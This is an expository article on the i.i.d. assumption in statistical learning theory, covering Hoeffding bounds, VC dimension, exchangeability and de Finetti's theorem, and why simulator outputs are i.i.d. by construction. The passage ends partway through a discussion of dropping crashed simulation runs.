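# Does the i.i.d. assumption of learning theory hold for simulated data, and what breaks when it does not?

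## What is an i.i.d. sample, and where does learning theory use it?

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies prediction from examples. A learning algorithm fits a model to a finite set of examples and applies the model to new cases. The theory gives conditions under which good performance on the examples carries over to the new cases, and it bounds how much performance can differ between the two. Most of its classical results assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Roughly, this means that every example comes from the same source and no example carries information about another.

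For data collected from the world, such as medical records, photographs, or exam results, the i.i.d. assumption is a guess about how the data arose. Scientists and engineers also train models on the output of simulators, which are programs that turn inputs and random numbers into artificial observations. Whoever runs a simulator controls how it generates each observation, so they can make the assumption true by design, but they can also break it without noticing.

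### Risk, empirical risk and the two halves of the assumption

Most of what follows uses a small example from Seldin (2026), *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. A teacher wants to predict whether a student will pass the final exam from the student's average homework grade on a 100-point scale. The data are the average grade and exam result of each of last year's students. A simple model predicts "pass" if the grade is above a threshold and "fail" if it is below.

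Each prediction has a loss of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The risk of a model h, written R(h), is its expected loss on a new student drawn from a stated distribution. With this loss, the risk is the probability of a mistake. The empirical risk, R̂(h), is the model's average loss on the n students in the sample. The teacher can compute the empirical risk but wants to know the risk. The hypothesis class is the set of models from which the learning algorithm chooses, for instance the 101 whole-number thresholds from 0 to 100. A generalisation guarantee is a bound on the difference between risk and empirical risk that holds with a stated probability.

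Two samples are independent if knowing one gives you no information about the other. Formally, the probability that the first falls in any set A and the second in any set B is the product of the two separate probabilities. For n samples, the joint distribution must be the product of the n individual distributions, which is a stronger condition than independence of each pair. Samples are identically distributed if each one, taken alone, has the same distribution.

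Independence and identical distribution do not imply each other. If you deal two cards from a shuffled deck without putting the first one back, each card, taken alone, is a king with probability 4/52, so the two are identically distributed. They are not independent, because a king on the first draw makes a king on the second less likely. If you roll ten dice, some fair and some loaded, the rolls are independent but not identically distributed. Repeated rolls of one loaded die are i.i.d., even though the die favors some faces.

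### The guarantee for one fixed model

Suppose the teacher settles on a threshold of 50 before looking at any records, then collects n records to see how well it does. Write Zᵢ for the loss on student i, and E for an expected value. The empirical risk is the average of the Zᵢ. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, bounds the probability that this average is far from the expected loss it estimates. Seldin marks the key step in the proof. Let ε be a fixed margin and λ any positive number.

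1. The sum of the differences Zᵢ − E[Zᵢ] is at least nε exactly when exp(λ Σ(Zᵢ − E[Zᵢ])) is at least exp(λnε), because the exponential function is increasing.
2. Markov's inequality bounds the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level by its mean divided by that level. So the probability in question is at most exp(−λnε) · E[exp(λ Σ(Zᵢ − E[Zᵢ]))].
3. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent variables the mean of a product is the product of the means. The bound becomes exp(−λnε) times the product of the n terms E[exp(λ(Zᵢ − E[Zᵢ]))]. Independence enters here and nowhere else.
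4. A lemma, also Hoeffding's, caps each of those terms at exp(λ²/8), using only the fact that the loss lies between 0 and 1. The bound is now exp(−λnε + nλ²/8).
5. The choice λ = 4ε makes this as small as possible and leaves exp(−2nε²).

Running the argument again on −Zᵢ covers errors in the other direction, and adding the two probabilities gives 2·exp(−2nε²).

The five steps do not use identical distribution. They limit the probability of a large gap between the average loss and the average of the n expected values E[Z₁] to E[Zₙ], which may all be different. If the samples share one distribution, these expected values are equal. If next year's students also come from that distribution, the shared value is the risk R(h). The inequality becomes a generalisation guarantee only when both conditions hold. The probability that R̂(h) and R(h) differ by ε or more is then at most 2·exp(−2nε²).

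According to *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that writes learning theory in the proof-checking language Lean 4, Sonoda and colleagues formalised Hoeffding's lemma in that language in 2025. An error in the mathematics is therefore very unlikely, but a premise can still be false in an application.

If δ is the permitted failure probability, solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05 and the formula gives 737.8, so 738 students suffice. Halving the margin to 0.025 quadruples the requirement to 2,952. Keeping the margin at 0.05 but raising confidence from 95% to 99% increases the requirement only from 738 to 1,060. A teacher who worries only that the model is worse than it looks can use the one-sided bound, for which 600 students suffice at a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence.

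Apart from the bound on the loss, the formula does not depend on the model. A threshold on one grade and a neural network with billions of parameters therefore need the same 738 test cases, provided that nobody used those cases to build or choose the model. Otherwise the derivation fails at its first step, because the losses of a model fitted to the sample are no longer independent draws with mean R(h).

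### Choosing among many models

Learning uses the sample to choose a rule, so the proviso fails. If the teacher tries all 101 thresholds on the records and keeps the best, the empirical risk of that threshold is on average lower than its true risk. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. If enough poor archers try, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck.

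The remedy is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Let the class hold M models, and say that a model fails when its empirical risk differs from its risk by ε or more. By Hoeffding's inequality, each model fails with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²), so the probability that any of them fails is at most 2M·exp(−2nε²). If none fails, every model's empirical risk is within ε of its risk, including that of the model the algorithm picks, however it picks. The union bound holds even for dependent events, so the argument needs the i.i.d. assumption only for Hoeffding's inequality.

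The required sample size becomes n = ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²), which grows only logarithmically with M. At the same margin and confidence as before, n is 1,661 for the 101 thresholds and about 3,501 for a class of a million models, less than five times the figure for a single model.

The margin in the bound can still be too large to be useful when the class is very large. Seldin gives the example of predicting from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the sample is n draws from among them, and the class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the ID numbers. Some model in that class fits the sample perfectly. Its predictions are no better than chance for students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total, so its risk is at least 1/4. Because the class has 2^(2n) members, the margin never drops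 below 0.83 however large n becomes, even though the sample is i.i.d.

### Infinite classes and VC dimension

If the threshold can be any real number, M is infinite and the union bound is useless. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem in 1971 by observing that most of the models cannot be told apart on a finite sample. If n students are lined up by grade, a threshold can divide the line in only n + 1 ways, and two thresholds that divide it in the same way have the same empirical risk. The bound can therefore replace M with the number of distinct labellings that the class can produce on a set of points. The largest such number over all sets of a given size is called the growth function.

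The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension summarizes the growth function in one number, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because a threshold can pass or fail any single student but cannot pass the lower of two grades and fail the higher. For a flat boundary in the space of five separate homework grades it is 6. When the VC dimension is a finite number d, the growth function increases no faster than a polynomial of degree d, so its logarithm is small compared with n and the guarantee still holds. When the dimension is infinite, as for a class that can produce any labelling, the worst-case bound does not tighten as n grows.

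The proof in Georgia Tech's *A second look at the theory of generalization* has three steps, and the first two use both independence and identical distribution. The first step replaces the unknown risk with the empirical risk on a second, imaginary sample of n cases, independent of the real one and from the same distribution. The second pools the 2n cases and splits them in half at random, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because i.i.d. cases are interchangeable (the weaker property of exchangeability would be enough here). With the 2n cases held fixed, only finitely many labellings remain, and the proof applies the union bound to those. The last step applies a version of Hoeffding's inequality to the random split. The cases in each half are drawn without replacement and so are slightly dependent, but Hoeffding showed that his bound also covers this kind of dependence.

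The resulting bound is 4 times the growth function at 2n, multiplied by exp(−ε²n/8). For real-valued thresholds, with the same margin and confidence as before, it requires about 51,000 students, compared with 1,661 for whole-number thresholds. Little of that difference reflects a real gain in flexibility, and the constants in the proof account for a factor of sixteen. Bounds of this type hold for the worst case over all distributions, so a learner usually does better than they guarantee.

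### Three demands under one abbreviation

Seldin lists two assumptions behind all of these results: the samples are i.i.d., and new cases come from the same distribution as the samples. The first assumption requires the samples to be independent of one another and to share one distribution, so there are three conditions in total. People often use "i.i.d." for all three, although it doesn't cover the condition on new cases. The consequences of a failure are different for each condition.

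Records can be independent without sharing a distribution. For example, half of the teacher's 738 records might come from an ordinary year, when the threshold has a risk of 0.05, and half from a year with a much harder exam, when its risk is 0.25. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, so the empirical risk will very probably be within 0.05 of 0.15, the average risk over the two years. But it will be a poor estimate of the risk in either year.

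Even when the training records are independent and come from one distribution, the model may later be applied to cases from another. Seldin's example is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter. The empirical risk is still a good estimate of the risk on the training distribution, but that is no longer the risk that matters. Sometimes using the model causes the change. If a network operator reroutes traffic based on predictions of congestion, the rerouting invalidates the predictions. A larger n fixes neither problem. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), whose *Lecture notes* treat neural networks with statistical physics, say the main assumption of statistical learning theory is that training and test data come from the same distribution. They adopt this assumption and point out that their results therefore exclude distribution shift by definition.

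### One sample copied n times

Independence is the easiest of the three to overlook, because each record still looks normal when it fails. In an extreme case that Seldin sets as an exercise, a fair coin is tossed once and the result, 1 for heads or 0 for tails, is copied n times. Every entry in the list has the same distribution, with mean 1/2, and future tosses of the coin will have that distribution too. But the entries are not independent, and their average is either 0 or 1, so it misses the true mean by exactly 1/2 however large n is.

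The proof breaks at step 3. When the sample is n copies of one loss, the mean of the exponential no longer splits into a product and is instead the single term E[exp(λn(Z₁ − E[Z₁]))]. Applying Hoeffding's lemma to that term and choosing the best λ gives a two-sided bound of 2·exp(−2ε²). The sample size has cancelled out, so a million copies give the same bound as one observation. At a margin of 0.05, the bound on the probability of failure is 1.99, which is uninformative because a probability never exceeds 1.

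In the exam example, if a model with a risk of 0.1 is tested on one student copied 738 times, it has a 90% chance of getting that student right, in which case its empirical risk is zero. On 738 independent students, the chance of zero empirical risk would be less than 1 in 10³³. Real datasets seldom contain exact copies, and weaker guarantees often hold under milder dependence.

### What the guarantee is about

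Every probability in these derivations is over draws of the sample. The risk R(h) is fixed but unknown, while the empirical risk varies from one draw to the next. "95% confidence" means that if a great many teachers each collected 738 records by the same i.i.d. procedure and tested the same fixed threshold, at least 95% of them would find an empirical risk within 0.05 of the true risk. The rest would have misleading datasets, and they could not learn this from the theory. Similarly, a fair coin will almost never come up heads a thousand times in a row, but someone who saw only those tosses could not tell from that probability that the coin was fair.

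Both the guarantee and whether the samples are i.i.d. depend on how the samples were generated. A list of 738 correct predictions could come from an excellent model tested on independent students, or from a mediocre model tested on copies of one student. The losses are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the data were produced.

In *Generalization in Machine Learning via Analytical Learning Theory*, Kawaguchi, Bengio and colleagues (2018) propose a different kind of theory because classical theory treats the dataset as a random variable, even though no randomness remains once the dataset is specified. They bound the gap between risk and empirical risk for one particular dataset and one particular model, with no statistical assumptions. The bound is the product of how badly the dataset misrepresents the true distribution and how strongly the model's loss varies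 from case to case. It holds for both dependent and independent data.

However, the first factor depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows for real-world data. Kawaguchi and colleagues' general bound on that factor assumes that the dataset is i.i.d., and it again holds only with high probability over the draw of the dataset.

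## What justifies the assumption for data collected from the world?

We cannot tell from the records alone whether a sample is i.i.d., so people justify the assumption by random sampling from a list, by shuffling a fixed pool of data, or by a judgement that the order of the records carries no information. These justifications support different conclusions, and each can fail in ordinary ways.

### Random sampling from a list

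Suppose a school district has a list of the 20,000 students who took the exam last year. The teacher draws 738 names from it by lottery and looks up their records. If every draw is from the full list, so that the same name can come up twice, the sample is i.i.d. by design. Nothing about the students has to be random, because the lottery supplies the randomness. The distribution is the list itself, with a weight of 1/20,000 on each name, and the risk of a threshold is the share of the 20,000 students for whom it is wrong, which could be counted exactly from the full records.

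Surveys usually draw names without replacement, which makes the draws slightly dependent. This is obvious in the names, since 738 draws from 20,000 names never contain a repeat without replacement, while with replacement the chance of no repeat is about one in a million. The dependence hardly matters for the losses, which take only two values, right and wrong. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) reviews a bound by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman for k draws from an urn of n balls in c colours. Drawing with rather than without replacement changes the probability of any event defined by the colours drawn by at most ck/n. For two colours, 738 draws and 20,000 balls, that is 0.074. Hoeffding's inequality needs no correction because it also holds for draws without replacement.

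The guarantee applies only to the people on the list, and a list can leave people out. Suppose 1,000 students enrol in a course, 200 drop out before the exam, and the district lists only the 800 who sat it. A threshold is wrong for 5% of those 800 and would have been wrong for 30% of the students who left. Its risk over everyone who enrolled is 10%, but even a very large random sample from the list will give an estimate near 5%. This is a violation by selection, because whether a student has a record is related to what the teacher wants to predict. Banks have the same problem because they see repayments only from the people they lent to.

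### Shuffling a fixed pool

Often nobody drew a random sample, and the teacher simply has a folder of records. The usual practice is to shuffle the records, fit a model to the first part and test it on the rest. Shuffling makes the sequence exchangeable, whatever the records are and wherever they came from. This means that the sequence's joint distribution does not change when the order changes.

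That is enough for a version of learning theory that assumes no distribution behind the data. Höltgen and Williamson (2026), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, replace the distribution with a finite population and find that the classical results barely change. In their theorem, l training records are chosen from a fixed set of l + k, where k is at least l. For a class of VC dimension h, the share of possible training sets for which some model's error on the other k records differs from its training error by more than ε is below 9 · (2l)^h / h! · exp(−ε²l/4). For real-valued thresholds, keeping that share below 5% with ε = 0.05 requires about 25,700 training records and at least as many others. The classical bound in the previous section required about 51,000, and the difference comes from the constants in the proofs.

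The theorem is about counts, and it becomes a statement about probability only when each training set is equally likely, which the shuffle ensures. But it applies only to the pool of records that was shuffled. If the pool holds last year's records, a good test score means that the model would have done well on the rest of last year's records.

The assumption often fails because the distribution changes over time. Höltgen and Williamson point to models that predict income from US census data, whose accuracy falls with each year after the training year. They also trained pairs of models on data from the four largest states, one on 2017 alone and the other on 2014 to 2017. For about 10% of the people in the 2018 data, the two predictions differed by at least 10%, although the models were about equally accurate overall. A random split within one year would not reveal these effects, because the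 training and test sets would share that year's peculiarities.

### Judging that the order does not matter

In the third justification, the teacher uses no lottery or shuffle, but judges from how the records arose that their order is irrelevant, meaning that any rearrangement of the same results would have been equally probable. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable in this sense, but the terms of an exchangeable sequence can depend on each other.

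A bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone picks a coin without looking and tosses it forever. The first toss is heads with probability 0.5. If it is heads, the coin is probably the first one, and the probability of heads on the second toss rises to 0.82. The tosses are therefore dependent, but the probability of a sequence of results doesn't depend on their order. Once you know which coin it is, the tosses are i.i.d.

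In the 1930s the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones has this structure. For each such sequence there is exactly one probability distribution μ over the numbers p from 0 to 1 such that, for every n, the probability of a particular string of n results containing s ones is

∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n−s) dμ(p).

The sequence behaves as if someone drew a bias p from the distribution μ and then made independent tosses of a coin with that bias. In the example, μ puts half its weight on 0.9 and half on 0.1. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage later extended the theorem from zeros and ones to much more general observations, with a distribution Q in place of the bias p.

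This justifies the i.i.d. assumption without describing the mechanism that generates the data. Someone who judges an unlimited sequence to be exchangeable has to treat it as i.i.d. from an unknown distribution Q. The guarantees of the previous section then hold for each possible Q, so the empirical risk is close to the risk under the Q that was actually drawn, which may be far from the average risk over all possible Qs. In the coin example, the share of heads settles near 0.9 or near 0.1, never near 0.5.

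The single toss copied n times is also exchangeable, since reordering identical entries changes nothing. Its μ puts half the weight on a coin that always lands heads and half on one that never does. The copies predict further entries in the same list perfectly, but they don't help predict fresh tosses of the coin. So a judgement of exchangeability must cover the new cases as well as the old ones, and grouped data can fail this requirement. Suppose a hospital has 740 X-rays, ten from each of 74 patients. Once shuffled, the images may look interchangeable with each other, but the next patient's X-ray is not interchangeable with them, because many pairs of images in the file show the same bones and the new image matches none of them. A model can do well on the file by recognising patients, and test scores from a random split of the images are then too high.

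### What fails for finite sequences

De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite sequence, and Gavalakis and colleagues give a two-draw counterexample, due to Diaconis, for the finite case. An urn holds one red and one black ball. Drawing both gives red then black or black then red, each with probability 1/2, so the pair is exchangeable. If the pair were a mixture of i.i.d. draws with probability p of red, the probability of two reds would be the average of p² over the mixing distribution μ, and the probability of two blacks would be the average of (1 − p)². Both probabilities are zero here. The first average is zero only if p is always 0, and the second only if p is always 1, so no such mixture exists.

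The gap between exchangeable and i.i.d. data can be very large. Vovk (2026), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, considers the numbers from 1 to N in random order. This sequence is exchangeable, and its N entries are always different. For i.i.d. draws, the probability that N entries are all different and all between 1 and N is at most N!/N^N, which is 0.6% for N = 7 and shrinks exponentially as N grows. Similarly, a sequence of 1,000 coin tosses that always contains exactly 500 heads can be exchangeable, but no i.i.d. coin, fair or biased, produces that count with a probability above about 2.5%. Vovk therefore warns that shuffling a dataset makes it exchangeable but can leave it very far from i.i.d.

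Diaconis and Freedman proved an approximate version of the theorem in their 1980 paper *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*. If k observations are the start of an exchangeable sequence of length n, their distribution is close to a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. For observations with c possible values, the probability of any event differs by at most ck/n, so the first 10 of 1,000 exchangeable coin tosses are within 0.02 of a mixture of i.i.d. tosses. The approximation gets worse as the sample includes more of the sequence. For draws from an urn of red and black balls, *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) describes the error as roughly proportional to the fraction drawn. A teacher with 738 records out of a possible 20,000 introduces little error by assuming i.i.d. losses. If the teacher had all the records there will ever be, they would not be an i.i.d. sample, but the teacher would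 not need the assumption because there would be no more students to make predictions about.

### Is it a fair starting point?

Vovk argues that the i.i.d. assumption and exchangeability have the same empirical content for sequences that could go on indefinitely. An exchangeable distribution over such sequences is a mixture of i.i.d. distributions. Suppose a test rejects the i.i.d. assumption when the data fall in a set that has probability at most 5% under every i.i.d. distribution. The set's probability under a mixture is an average of these probabilities, so it is also at most 5%. Any test that is valid for one assumption is therefore valid for the other. The two assumptions differ in empirical content when someone fixes the number of observations in advance and treats them as a single batch.

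The difference has less effect on prediction than the numbers above suggest. Conformal prediction outputs a set of plausible answers and guarantees a limit on how often the set will miss the true one. This guarantee requires only exchangeability. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (Vovk, 2025) presents a result that goes back to Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman: any method that outputs sets with such a guarantee for i.i.d. data can be converted into a conformal predictor with little loss of precision. The stronger i.i.d. assumption would mainly help with data that would be very unusual for an i.i.d. source.

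None of this makes the assumption true of the world. Vovk recalls that Jacob Bernoulli used it in the first law of large numbers, and that Leibniz objected that causes change, and so probabilities do too. The statistician Philip Dawid has complained that nearly all of statistics and machine learning treats data as a bag of exchangeable items, which he finds limiting, and Vovk shares the feeling. But Vovk thinks it is better to ask whether the i.i.d. case is a good place to begin, since more realistic cases may reduce to it in some way, and people have found ingenious ways to relax it. He says his views have drifted over the years and he is still uncertain.

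Höltgen and Williamson are more hostile to the idea of a data-generating distribution. They accept it as a useful idealisation for very stable sources, such as gambling devices and pseudorandom number generators, but want researchers to drop it for predictions about people. In one of their examples, a bank has millions of records but only three people with a particular combination of very high income and other favourable attributes, two of whom happened to default. If the distribution is just the population's own frequencies, the "true" probability of default for such people is 2/3, a figure no sensible bank would use. This is a good argument against treating frequencies in small groups as facts of nature. It doesn't count against the guarantees for simple classes such as thresholds, which never estimate a separate probability for each kind of person, and their own theorem recovers those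 guarantees for finite populations.

### What the data can reveal

Data can provide evidence against exchangeability. According to *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), the standard method of testing it as the data arrive, which works like a bet, goes back to Vovk and colleagues in 2003.

1. Give each record a score for how typical it looks, for example how well the exam result fits the homework grade.
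2. When a new record arrives, find the rank of its score among all the scores so far, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and break ties at random.
3. If the sequence is exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank. The fractions are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
4. Start with a stake of 1 and bet, at odds that are fair for uniform fractions, that the next fraction will fall in some part of the range. If the sequence is exchangeable, no betting strategy makes money on average.

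The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, by an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. A bettor whose stake reaches 20 can reject exchangeability at the 5% level, and the test stays valid even if they check after every record. The limit is cautious. In an example in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), the stake under one betting scheme reached 20 within 200 exchangeable observations only about 2.5% of the time.

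These tests can be extremely sensitive, but they can also miss large changes. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulated 10,000 pairs (x, y) with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 1/2, then moved both means to 2 for another 10,000 pairs. The stake grew past 10²⁵⁵. When he moved the means much further, to 20 for x and 10 for y, the stake shrank. Both runs scored each pair by the probability density of y given x. With a correlation of 1/2, a rise of 20 in x predicts a rise of 10 in y, so the new pairs looked as typical as the old ones. The predictions of y from x stayed valid, but the change would matter to someone who wanted the average of y. For independent records, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) gives the general rule that a change is invisible to every test built on a given score exactly when the score has the same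 distribution before and after. A second score, such as the distance from the old centre, would have caught this change but may miss others.

A better score cannot close the gap entirely. If two schools' records follow the same distribution until one school makes its exam much harder after the 738th record, no test on the first 738 records can tell the schools apart. Tests also cannot detect a cause that all the records share. If every record comes from one unusually gifted year group, the sequence may be exchangeable, and by de Finetti's theorem it will look like an i.i.d. sample from the wrong distribution. Shuffling the file before testing it destroys the evidence too, because the shuffled file is exchangeable whatever the original was.

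### Is the argument circular?

If no finite record can establish the i.i.d. assumption, a guarantee derived from it may seem to prove nothing. Kim and Kang (2026) make this objection formally in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*. They count a derivation as learning only if its premises are axioms, definitions, recorded observations, or consequences of these. The i.i.d. assumption is none of these, so it can enter only as an extra axiom. They argue that the derivation is circular when the learning target is itself a true probability.

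Rain forecasting illustrates their argument. A forecaster wants the true probability of rain tomorrow given everything that has happened so far, which may change from day to day. The forecaster's error is the share of days on which the forecast differs from the true probability. Counting those days requires knowing the true probability on each one, which can't be determined from the weather, since it could rain whether the probability was 0.3 or 0.9. The i.i.d. assumption avoids this problem by treating the probability as the same every day, but whether it is the same is part of what the forecaster set out to learn. Kim and Kang grant that the derivation is logically valid and that the theory is useful for working out how much data a given accuracy requires.

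The standard reply is that a guarantee is conditional. If the records are i.i.d., the empirical risk will probably be close to the risk, but the guarantee does not establish that they are i.i.d. In the comments under the blog post *guarantee is another word for assumption* (2019), one participant calls a guarantee "a logical implication from assumptions", and the point of the exchange is that people should state those assumptions along with the guarantee.

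Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a similar reply to a related worry. The theorems imply that no learning algorithm is better than another on average over all possible worlds. In the paper's example, someone predicts on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Of the eight possible histories, every prediction rule is always right in one, wrong once in three, wrong twice in three, and always wrong in one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that many standard algorithms take a hypothesis class as an input, and that one can fairly ask only that these algorithms do well relative to that class. Nobody first has to prove that the world is one in which learning succeeds. They discuss the choice of class, but the same reasoning applies to the i.i.d. assumption. The example also shows that data can be i.i.d. even when no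 rule predicts better than chance. Giving the eight histories equal weight amounts to three independent tosses of a fair coin, so the mornings are i.i.d. and every rule has a risk of 1/2.

This weakens the charge of circularity for problems like the teacher's. The teacher sees whether each student passed, and can count the errors without knowing any true probability. The i.i.d. assumption allows any risk from 0 to 1, so the teacher needs the 738 results to conclude that a threshold is wrong for about 10% of students. Kim and Kang are right that the margin of 0.05 holds whatever the record contains, but the estimate it surrounds comes from the record. Their own standard is also very hard to meet. Their example of genuine learning is the probability of a sentence within the finite collection of everything people have said or written up to some date, which a machine can find by counting. They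 leave open how to define the probability of a sentence that nobody has used yet, and the teacher cares about new cases.

The i.i.d. assumption still needs support that the data themselves cannot give. Drawing the examples by lottery from a list provides that support, as does generating them with a program whose author wrote the sampling step. A teacher with a folder of old exam results can rely only on what they know about how the folder was filled.

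## When does a simulator produce i.i.d. samples by construction?

A simulator produces i.i.d. samples when every run applies the same program to its own independent random input. The proof is short, and whoever runs the simulator can ensure that these conditions hold.

### The basic fact

*Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) introduces its subject with a program that simulates throwing a ball with the same force each time. The program takes a throwing angle, adds a random tailwind and a random measurement error, and returns the recorded distance.

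Let Uᵢ be all the random inputs to run i, here the angle, the tailwind and the measurement error. Uᵢ determines the output, so Xᵢ = g(Uᵢ), where g is the program. Suppose U₁ to Uₙ are i.i.d. and g is the same in every run. For a set A of outputs, let g⁻¹(A) be the set of inputs that g maps into A.

1. The output Xᵢ falls in a set Aᵢ exactly when Uᵢ falls in g⁻¹(Aᵢ). So the probability that every Xᵢ falls in its Aᵢ equals the probability that every Uᵢ falls in its g⁻¹(Aᵢ).
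2. The inputs are independent, so this probability is the product of the n separate probabilities P(Uᵢ ∈ g⁻¹(Aᵢ)).
3. By step 1, applied to one run at a time, each factor equals P(Xᵢ ∈ Aᵢ). The joint probability of the outputs is therefore the product of their separate probabilities, which is the definition of independence.
4. The inputs share one distribution and g does not change, so P(Uᵢ ∈ g⁻¹(A)) is the same number for every i. The outputs are identically distributed.

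The proof works for any program g, including a chaotic one or one with millions of lines of code. It doesn't require a formula for the distribution of the outputs, which is the simulated distribution. The program and its inputs define that distribution, whereas Höltgen and Williamson doubt that data about people come from a true distribution.

An output can also be a large object, such as a year of simulated weather. The 365 days within a run depend on each other, but the yearly records from separate runs are i.i.d. If runs use different amounts of randomness, Uᵢ is an infinite list of random numbers, and each run reads as many as it needs.

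### Four conditions

The premises of the proof amount to four conditions on how someone runs the simulator.

- Each run needs fresh randomness. Suppose the program draws one tailwind in the morning and uses it for 1,000 throws with fresh angles. Each throw, taken alone, has the right distribution, but the average distance settles at the value for that morning's wind.
- The input distribution must stay fixed. If the angles go through 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 90 degrees, the distances are independent but each has its own distribution. Picking each angle at random from the same 91 values makes them i.i.d.
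- The program must stay the same. If someone fixes a bug after run 500, the file contains samples from two distributions.
- No state may carry over. If each throw starts with the wind left over from the previous throw, Xᵢ depends on Uᵢ₋₁ as well as on Uᵢ.

The first and last conditions ensure independence, and the middle two ensure identical distribution. The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a leftover variable doesn't matter if it never affects the output. The proof also assumes truly random numbers, but computers normally use pseudorandom ones.

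### Simulation-based inference

The ball example comes from simulation-based inference, a family of methods that scientists use in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. These methods work backwards from an observation to the simulator inputs, or parameters, that could have produced it. Suppose someone measures a throw of 13 metres and wants to know the angle. The prior is the distribution of plausible angles before the measurement, here a bell curve cut off at 0 and 90 degrees. The posterior is the distribution of angles given the 13 metres. It has two peaks because a flat throw and a steep throw can both travel that far.

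A common method, neural posterior estimation, trains a network to output the posterior for any distance.

1. Draw an angle θᵢ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with θᵢ and fresh noise εᵢ, and record the distance xᵢ.
3. Keep the pair (θᵢ, xᵢ) and repeat. Deistler and colleagues made 1,000 pairs.
4. Train a network q, which turns a distance into a distribution over angles, to make the average of −log q(θᵢ | xᵢ) small. This loss is large when the network gives little probability to the angle that actually produced the distance.

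The pairs are i.i.d. by the basic fact, with Uᵢ = (θᵢ, εᵢ) and a function g that returns both the angle and the distance. The angle and distance within a pair depend on each other, and the network learns from that dependence, but one pair carries no information about another. According to *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026), inference with a fixed prior thus reduces to supervised learning on simulated pairs. The distance corresponds to the student's homework grade and the angle to the exam result.

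The expected loss splits into two parts:

E[−log q(θ | x)] = E[−log p(θ | x)] + E[KL(p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x))].

Here p(θ | x) is the true posterior, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they agree. The first part does not depend on the network, so the network with the lowest expected loss outputs the true posterior, even though nobody has computed a posterior for any pair. The average loss on fresh pairs is an unbiased estimate of the left-hand side. Comparing this average for two networks can show which is closer to the true posterior on average, but usually not how close either one is, because the first part is unknown.

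Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly, because −log q has no upper limit. It does apply to a yes-or-no check of whether the true angle in each fresh pair lies inside a region that holds 90% of the network's probability. With 738 fresh pairs, the measured share of hits is within 0.05 of its true value with 95% confidence. The result is an average over all simulated throws, so the network could still be wrong about a rare distance. A network that ignored the distance and always returned the prior would also pass, because the true angle lies in the prior's 90% region 90% of the time. The guarantee covers only throws that the simulator could have produced, and a network trained on bad simulations will make poor predictions on real data, as *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) points out.

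Researchers sometimes draw the parameters from another distribution, called a proposal, to concentrate on interesting values. *Don't Cut Corners* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying each pair's loss by the ratio of its parameter's prior density to its proposal density. The pairs are then i.i.d. from the proposal's distribution, and the expected weighted loss equals the expected loss under the prior, as long as the proposal can produce every parameter the prior can. The correction reduces precision. If a loss lies between 0 and 1 and the largest weight is 10, the weighted loss can reach 10, and Hoeffding's inequality requires 100 times as many pairs for the same guarantee, 73,778 instead of 738.

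### Runs that crash or time out

Many simulators fail for some inputs. A simulated neuron may never fire, leaving no electrical spike to measure, and a numerical method may return infinity or "not a number" (NaN). The sbi toolbox, which is widely used for simulation-based inference, by default drops every run whose output contains such a value, according to its documentation page *Can the algorithms deal with invalid data, e.g., NaN or inf?* *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) describes this as routine and adds that some researchers also clip or discard extreme results.

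The runs that remain are still i.i.d. if the filter is a fixed rule that looks at one run at a time. Let a be the probability that a run passes. The first kept output lies in a set A with probability

Σₖ (1 − a)^(k−1) · P(X ∈ A and X passes) = P(X ∈ A and X passes) / a,

where k counts the runs up to and including the first that passes. The right-hand side is the probability of A given that the run passes. The next run uses fresh randomness, so the search starts again from scratch, and the second kept output has the same distribution and is independent of the first. The filter therefore preserves the i.i.d. property but replaces the simulated distribution with a filtered one. Nothing in the remaining file shows that the replacement took place.

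Whether dropping crashed runs matters depends on what the model learns. Suppose a throw is either flat or steep, with equal prior probability, and we simulate 1,000 of each. Flat throws never crash the program, and 100 of them land at 13 metres. Of the steep throws, 900 crash it and 20 land at 13 metres. Given a distance of 13 metres, the probability that the throw was steep is 20/120, or 1/6. Dropping the crashed runs removes none of these 120 throws, so neural posterior estimation still gives 1/6.

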